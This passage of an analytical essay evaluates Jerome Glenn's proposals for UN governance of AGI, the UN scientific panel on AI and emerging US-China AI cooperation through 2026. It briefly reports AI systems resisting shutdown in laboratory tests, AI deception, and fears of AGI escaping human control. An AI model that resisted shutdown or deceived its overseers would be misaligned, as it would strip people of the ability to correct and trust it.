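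| Decentralised semi-autonomous "TransInstitution" | A new kind of body with no single centre of control | Hardest to establish, because the concepts are new |

Glenn thought the last model could be the most effective, but in the same talk he asked parliaments for something much closer to the first, a convention with a UN agency to enforce it. This is understandable, because he also considered the first model the easiest to grasp, and delegates can't easily vote for an institution that nobody has built. But he was promoting a type of agency whose main defect he had just pointed out.

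In his January 2026 essay, Glenn explained why the nuclear model is a poor fit. Uranium can't rewrite its own atomic code and isn't smarter than people, and scientists understand how nuclear reactions occur. An IAEA inspector can weigh and seal a container of uranium and expect to find the same material there the next year, but an AGI could change between inspections, so the agency would have to keep changing its tests. For his 2025 book, Glenn's project assessed five governance models and 40 possible regulations. David Wood, who helped write the questions for the book's expert interviews, reported in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (dw2, 2025) that 229 people took part in its online survey.

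### What the AGI panel requested

The AGI panel's 2025 report asked the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider four measures, which Wood quoted at length on dw2:

- An observatory would track AGI research and give member states early warnings, drawing on the UN's scientific panel on AI.
- A certification system would identify good practice and verify that an AGI was secure, under control and not deceptive.
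- A framework convention would set shared objectives and sort AGI into levels of risk. The lowest levels might need only common standards, while the highest might need licences or joint international research facilities. It would also define "red lines" that developers must not cross.
- A feasibility study would examine whether to create a UN agency for AGI.

The framework convention partly addresses the complaint about static institutions, because states can agree on its broad aims first and add detailed protocols later, as they did with climate change. The observatory would be the easiest to set up, because it needs information from developers but doesn't have to restrict what they do.

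Certification is the most difficult. The panel wrote that leading developers had "no viable proposal so far" for preventing the worst risks with high confidence. If developers don't know how to make an AGI safe, an inspector is unlikely to know how to certify that it is. Inspectors could still usefully refuse certificates, because it is easier to show that a model deceives people than to show that it never will.

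The request for an agency has become more modest. In 2023 Glenn wanted the Assembly to create one to enforce the convention. A year later, 230 people signed The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which asked for a "committee of the willing" to draft a convention that could lead to an agency. The 2025 panel asked only for a feasibility study, and in May 2026 Glenn proposed a committee of the willing to carry it out. States are more likely to agree to a study than to an agency. But Glenn also wants the agency in place by November 2028, and the UN hasn't yet commissioned the study.

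### What came of Montevideo

Glenn got part of what he wanted from the Montevideo summit. Its outcome document, published by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, calls on parliaments to work with the UN Secretary-General's office on a UN Convention on Artificial Intelligence, and to "consider developing" national strategies that include rules for both narrow AI and future AGI. According to The Millennium Project, the head of the Slovenian delegation suggested including a convention during the closing session. The document defines AGI and reports that many experts think it possible within five years. But the proposed convention is on AI in general, and the document doesn't mention an AGI agency or licences.

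Glenn's later summary of the document is stronger than its text. In his slides from autumn 2025, under the heading "Parliaments agree on safe AGI cooperation", he wrote that 70 parliamentary delegations and the Inter-Parliamentary Union had agreed to cooperate on developing AGI regulations. The document encourages parliaments to exchange ideas and harmonise standards, but on AGI rules it asks them only to "consider" acting. Conference participants wrote it, and they could not commit their parliaments to anything.

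After the summit, Glenn met an official at Uruguay's foreign ministry who said he would form a group of Latin American countries to propose a convention at the General Assembly. Glenn's allies were still asking for a convention a year later, and Glenn still listed it among his requests in May 2026.

### The missing briefing

The AGI panel's report had some official support early on. In its Bratislava Declaration of April 2025, published by the United Nations, the Council of Presidents welcomed the interim version and asked its chairman to send the final one to the General Assembly's president for "consideration and further action". The Council didn't endorse the report's recommendations. In the same declaration, it supported a special session of the Assembly, but for the UN's 80th anniversary rather than AGI.

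On 28 May, The Millennium Project announced that the president had received the report and that UN briefings were expected "in the coming months". On 30 September, The Millennium Project (2025) reported that Glenn's meetings in New York were "paving the way" for an informal group of countries to lead on AGI. Glenn wrote in October that the briefing was being arranged, and in December he expected the Council's Riyadh declaration to call for it. He promised to send his readers the text once it was official, but in November 2026 his trip report on The Millennium Project's website still included neither the text nor an update.

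By March 2026, Glenn and more than thirty others were asking for the same briefing in the *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* from The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term global problems. They also asked for the "immediate distribution" of the report to member states, which suggests that few had received it ten months after publication. In August, The Millennium Project (2026) released another report by Glenn, with five scenarios for AGI governance up to 2035. The announcement mentioned neither a briefing nor a special session, and as of early December 2026 there is no public record that either has been arranged. Private conversations with diplomats may have taken place, but they wouldn't replace a briefing open to all 193 states.

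One difficulty is that the letters went to the president of the General Assembly, who couldn't grant the main request, a special session, alone. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council or a majority of member states (97 governments) must request one. The president could help by arranging a briefing, but serves for only a year. Annalena Baerbock, who discussed AGI with Glenn over dinner, left office in September 2026.

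### The UN's own scientific panel

While Glenn was waiting, the UN set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members and Yoshua Bengio as one of its two chairs. Bengio had served on Glenn's AGI panel, and Glenn hoped the new body would create a working group on AGI, but it didn't. In a message that Glenn quoted in May 2026, Bengio said that one group was looking at misalignment and security, but that members were much more worried about current harms, inequality and concentration of power. Some resisted anything "more hypothetical". He expected the panel to mention deception by AI, but not loss of control as a plausible consequence. Ordinary academics resisted as well as members with ties to industry, so commercial interests can't fully explain the resistance.

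The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a transcript from 19 June, confirms the first part of the message. Bengio listed seven working groups on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, but none devoted to AGI. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told the Assembly that the forthcoming report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it.

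The published report came closer to Glenn's fears than Bengio's message had suggested. At the press briefing on 1 July, Ressa gave "control is not guaranteed" as one of three headlines and said that systems had resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. According to UNRIC's UN news page *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the panel warned of catastrophic damage from AI, whether it acts by itself or people deliberately misuse it. The panel also worked faster than Glenn had predicted. In The Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), he had said it would need a year to produce its first findings. The preliminary report came out less than five months after the members' appointment, though the first full report isn't due until 2027.

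An AGI working group might not have given Glenn what he wanted anyway. The open letter had asked for a group on the *governance* of AGI, but the panel doesn't recommend policies. When the Al Jazeera reporter asked why it hadn't proposed an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise its work. A working group could have assessed the evidence for loss of control and left governments to decide on licences and agencies.

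Governments discussed the findings in Geneva a few days later, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying their risks. These resemble the certification system that Glenn's panel wanted. Guterres didn't ask for an AI agency, though Glenn's Montevideo slides record that Guterres supported one in July 2023. One of the Dialogue's chairs said its aim was to understand countries' differences rather than eliminate them. It won't meet again until 2027. Glenn told the parliamentarians in 2023 that UN governance of AI was "inevitable". Three years later, the UN has a scientific panel and a yearly discussion, neither of which can bind AI developers.

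### Decentralised developers

In October 2025, Glenn took his proposals to a summit in Istanbul organised by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI and wrote the foreword to Glenn's book. Goertzel wants many independent groups to build AGI together, so that no company or government owns it. In his trip report for The Millennium Project, Glenn wrote that attendees tended to expect AGI to bring the greatest concentration of power in history, unless decentralised development and international coordination succeed.

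Glenn shares this fear, and his panel lists it among six dangers. But licensing could make the problem worse. Large companies can afford the lawyers and auditors a licence requires, while volunteers often can't, and a government that issues licences can favour its friends. The panel's risk levels could help by sparing small projects from the strictest rules. It is harder to see how a regulator would deal with a network that thousands of people run on their own computers, since it has no owner to license and can't be shut down from one place. Glenn doesn't address this in his slides from that autumn.

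Wood, who also spoke in Istanbul, offers a partial answer on dw2. He thinks small and decentralised laboratories are less likely to gather enough computing power to reach a breakthrough first, so regulators can concentrate on the few companies that make advanced chips and the large data centres that use them. This works best while the most capable systems need huge data centres, and less well if a network can start with a powerful model that someone else has trained and released.

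### Can the UN move fast enough?

Wood supports the AGI panel's report but is pessimistic that the General Assembly will ever pay enough attention to AGI. His first choice is now a global pause on new kinds of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI, until people can be highly confident that such AGI would be beneficial. He put the chance of a pause at about two in three. Some people who replied to him online thought it impossible, and one put it at 1%. A pause would need much of what Glenn's plan needs, including monitors and agreements between rival states, so a slow UN is a problem for both. Wood suggests starting with simpler agreements among fewer countries, which could begin without a vote of the whole Assembly. Glenn's committee of the willing could work the same way.

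Glenn's own reply is partly moral. In his autumn slides he quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that the task may be impossible "but we have to try", and called this the only moral position. He also argues from history that many people in the 1950s and 1960s thought nuclear war was inevitable, but shared fear of an uncontrolled arms race led to agreements to manage it. That is a good answer to people who think rivals can never agree, but a weaker one if the worry is that they will agree too late. The first treaty to ban most nuclear tests came in 1963, 18 years after the first bomb, and Glenn has allowed three years for AGI.

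## Why does he think the United States and China can cooperate, and is he right?

In his UN paper, Glenn bases his case on the Cold War, writing that the United States and China could agree to manage AGI just as the United States and the Soviet Union managed nuclear weapons. The two countries lead the race to build AGI, so rules that left out either of them would achieve little. Neither would be safe if an AGI escaped human control, whichever country built it, so each has a selfish reason to accept limits if the other accepts them too.

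His talks can blur the differences between three claims: that the two countries need to cooperate, that they could, and that they have begun to. Someone could agree that they need to cooperate and still think that neither government will act on that need.

### Why would either side agree?

The need for cooperation is the best supported of these claims, provided that AGI could escape control, because neither country's laws can prevent an accident in the other's laboratories. But a shared danger won't necessarily make both governments want an agreement, because a government that expects to build AGI first may decide to take the risk.

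Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values winning at 100, losing at −100 and an AGI that escapes control at −1,000, and that an agreement worth 0 would remove the danger. If the government has an even chance of winning, the race is worth 0 on average without an escape, so any risk of one makes the agreement better. If it has an 80% chance of winning, the race is worth 60 without an escape, and the agreement is better only if the risk of one is above about 6%. This is why the country that is ahead is harder to persuade than the one that is behind. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

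Each side would also have to know that the other was keeping its promises. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. It allowed underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. AI is closer to the underground case, since a satellite can spot a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, and they made verification a key part of the agreement because the parties don't trust each other. Glenn's panel wanted verification too, but his Cold War comparison leaves out how much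 the difficulty of verification limited the first nuclear agreements.

His favourite quotation about the race also points away from cooperation. In the *Horizons* essay, Glenn wrote that Vladimir Putin "famously warned" that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin said this in 2017 (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). Glenn treats it as evidence that governments see AGI as a prize, and in the UN paper he set it beside China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He admitted that the plan never uses the term "AGI", but assumed that both Putin and the Chinese planners meant it, because narrow AI already existed. That doesn't follow, because a country can aim to lead in a technology that already exists.

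Glenn leaves out Putin's next remark, reported in AIwire's *Putin* (2017), that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly. The full statement supports Glenn's argument better than the part he quotes, because a leader who fears someone else's monopoly has a reason to negotiate.

Glenn used the phrase "geopolitical synergies" in the title of his June 2025 Turku talk but didn't define it on his slides. He probably meant that rival states can gain more from working together than from competing. In the UN paper, he named "zero-sum" thinking about power as one cause of the AGI race, and he wanted AGIs to look for synergies with one another. The nearest thing to an example in the slides is the pair of General Assembly resolutions at the start.

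### What did the two countries agree in 2023 and 2024?

The American resolution, which the Assembly adopted in March 2024, is about using safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The Chinese one, from July, is about helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Each government supported the other's text, and both passed without a vote. But neither resolution is binding, both leave out military AI, and Glenn himself wrote in *Horizons* that they "do not address managing AGI". They show the two governments can agree on a text when neither has to give anything up.

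Glenn made a stronger claim in his slides from November 2025. Under the heading "US-China Agree on Safe AI Cooperation", he listed a public agreement in November 2023 and secret meetings in June and October of that year, "possibly on-going". He didn't name the agreement. It could be the Bletchley Declaration, which both countries signed at a summit in Britain that November, or the agreement Presidents Biden and Xi made in California two weeks later to hold government talks on AI. The second seems more likely, because The Millennium Project's *AGI Background* (2024), a one-page briefing sheet, lists Bletchley separately from "US-China AI cooperation talks".

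Neither of these set rules for AGI. The briefing sheet classes the Bletchley Declaration as a document about narrow AI, which is a little unfair because the declaration warns of catastrophic harm from highly capable general-purpose models. But the declaration commits its signatories to little beyond further cooperation. The agreement in California led to a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. They talked mainly about AI weapons, deepfakes and misinformation, according to DailyAI's *US and China meet for another ‘secret’ AI safety talk in Switzerland* (2024).

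The secret meetings of 2023 were almost certainly not between governments. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had held confidential talks in Geneva in July and October 2023 with experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. Those dates nearly match Glenn's. Officials on both sides reportedly knew about the talks, but companies and academics can't make promises for a state. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, or CISS, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had already begun unofficial talks on AI and security in October 2019 and have held 14 rounds.

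The 2024 briefing sheet was more careful than the later slides. It said the official talks "might be exploring AGI governance", but that this was not publicly known. Glenn's evidence from 2023 and 2024 does not support a stronger claim.

### His own dealings with China

Glenn himself also met the science councillor of the Chinese embassy in Washington on 8 March 2024, after the councillor asked to discuss his AGI study, according to The Millennium Project's *Meeting with the Science Councilor of the Embassy of China* (2024). The meeting apparently lasted two hours, but the notice doesn't record the councillor's views. Learning about research abroad is part of a science councillor's job, so the request is good evidence of curiosity but only weakly suggests that Beijing wanted an agreement.

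Lan Xue is a more important contact. He served on the AGI panel and met Glenn privately during the UN meetings of September 2025, as The Millennium Project reported. He also endorsed Glenn's book. SAFN's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an announcement from Glenn's South Asian network, lists him as an adviser to the Chinese government, and he helps lead China's AI safety institute. Xue can carry ideas to Beijing, but his membership doesn't commit the Chinese government to the panel's proposals. He also sounds less satisfied with existing cooperation than Glenn does in his slides. At an event with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he called the regional and bilateral agreements on AI "fragmented", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

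The Millennium Project reported that the Council of Presidents and Zhejiang University International Business School, part of a Chinese public university, organised and sponsored Glenn's visit to Shanghai and Hangzhou in May 2026. Such sponsorship is common for invited speakers, and Glenn had been making the same proposals for years, but it is relevant to his hopeful remarks about China. Besides the Council briefing and the education conference, he visited BrainCo, which makes brain-computer interfaces, and the technology company Ant Group, and met students at Tongji University. The Millennium Project's account mentions no negotiations with Chinese officials about AGI.

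### Was there a "G2" agreement in the making?

In the interview recorded on 7 July 2026, Glenn described what Di Berardo summarized as "quiet moves toward a G2 regulatory agreement" to contain the race. "G2" is a nickname for the United States and China acting as a pair. Such an agreement could avoid the delays of the General Assembly, though the other 191 member states would have no say in it.

Part of this was already public. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. But governments can hold a dialogue without wanting to regulate anything together. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials supported this one because it would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Glenn may have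 heard more in private, but there is no public evidence of a draft regulatory agreement.

The dialogue produced some results over the following months. In September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first session on AI as part of their trade talks, according to the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI in general, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

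The channel is for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. This is close to what Glenn wants from an early-warning system. But neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

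Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These promises differ, because a small drone strike is a military decision but perhaps not a major action. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Still, the agreement goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

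The United States and China had begun cooperating on AI by December 2026, so Glenn was right in July that they were moving in that direction. The cooperation consisted of talks, a warning channel and a promise about military decisions. It is still unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue itself met by its November deadline, and none of the published commitments limits how either country develops AGI.

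### Copied models, chips and a rival organisation

The two governments were also in open conflict over AI. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Beijing had already called such accusations "groundless" (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026). Yet at talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

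The dispute makes an agreement harder. If a follower can catch up cheaply by copying, the leader has less reason to trust limits on large training runs. American companies may also hesitate to share their testing methods if they think Chinese rivals will use those methods to improve their own models. But Trump and Xi still agreed on the warning channel two and a half weeks after the accusation.

Computer chips are a longer-running dispute. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, AsiaOne reported. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of Shanghai's World AI Conference in July, found that export controls and blacklists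 had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. Several people there argued that the controls make AI less safe, because laboratories short of chips have fewer to spare for testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. Supporters reply that the controls gain time.

China has meanwhile set up an institution without the United States. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains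 with allies such as Japan and Britain.

WAICO competes less directly with Glenn's plan than it first appears to, because its early programme offers developing countries training and access to technology rather than setting rules for the most advanced models. Graylin and colleagues suggested that Western countries could join as observers and work on its testing standards. Still, two competing blocs are a poor starting point for a single UN convention, and each could write standards that suit its founder.

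### How far could cooperation go?

The best evidence for Glenn's view is what Chinese leaders say. MIRI collected such statements going back to 2017. In 2023 China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and the foreign ministry supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. On 17 July 2026, ten days after Glenn's interview, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency systems. These statements are close to Glenn's proposals. But MIRI was looking for encouraging statements and itself wants an agreement, so its list can't show how typical they are or how much they affect policy.

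Specialists disagree about what Xi meant. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, wrote in DigiChina's forum that it was his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. She added that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or cybersecurity, and that it wasn't clear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real change of attitude, which she linked to Chinese models approaching the frontier. Her explanation would support Glenn's argument, because it implies that China will take the danger more seriously as its systems improve.

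Graylin and colleagues were less encouraging. They found that Chinese regulators still cared mostly about information security and political content. They thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to succeed, but that joint work against people who would use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons had better prospects. This is a problem for Glenn, who is counting on a shared fear of an out-of-control race. He could instead cite the weapons and infrastructure attacks on his panel's list when making his case to Beijing.

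The same visitors did find support for one of his ideas. Several Chinese participants said unprompted that they favoured an international standard for safety evaluation, similar to the IAEA's. They were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. One proposal for cooperating without trust drew on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet warships that met at sea. For AI, the two countries could agree on what counts as an incident, how to report it and which tests to recognise, while keeping their own laws.

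That is a more realistic model for the next few years than a treaty with licences and a UN agency. During the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular exchanges of information and setting red lines only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. The 2026 dialogue is following roughly that order. It may be the only order available, but it doesn't fit Glenn's three-year deadline.

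The warning channel will be a better test of whether the two countries can cooperate than another declaration, because a government that uses it to report a dangerous failure in one of its own country's models will embarrass a leading company and give the other country useful information. If either government does so, Glenn will have much stronger evidence for cooperation than his slides provide.
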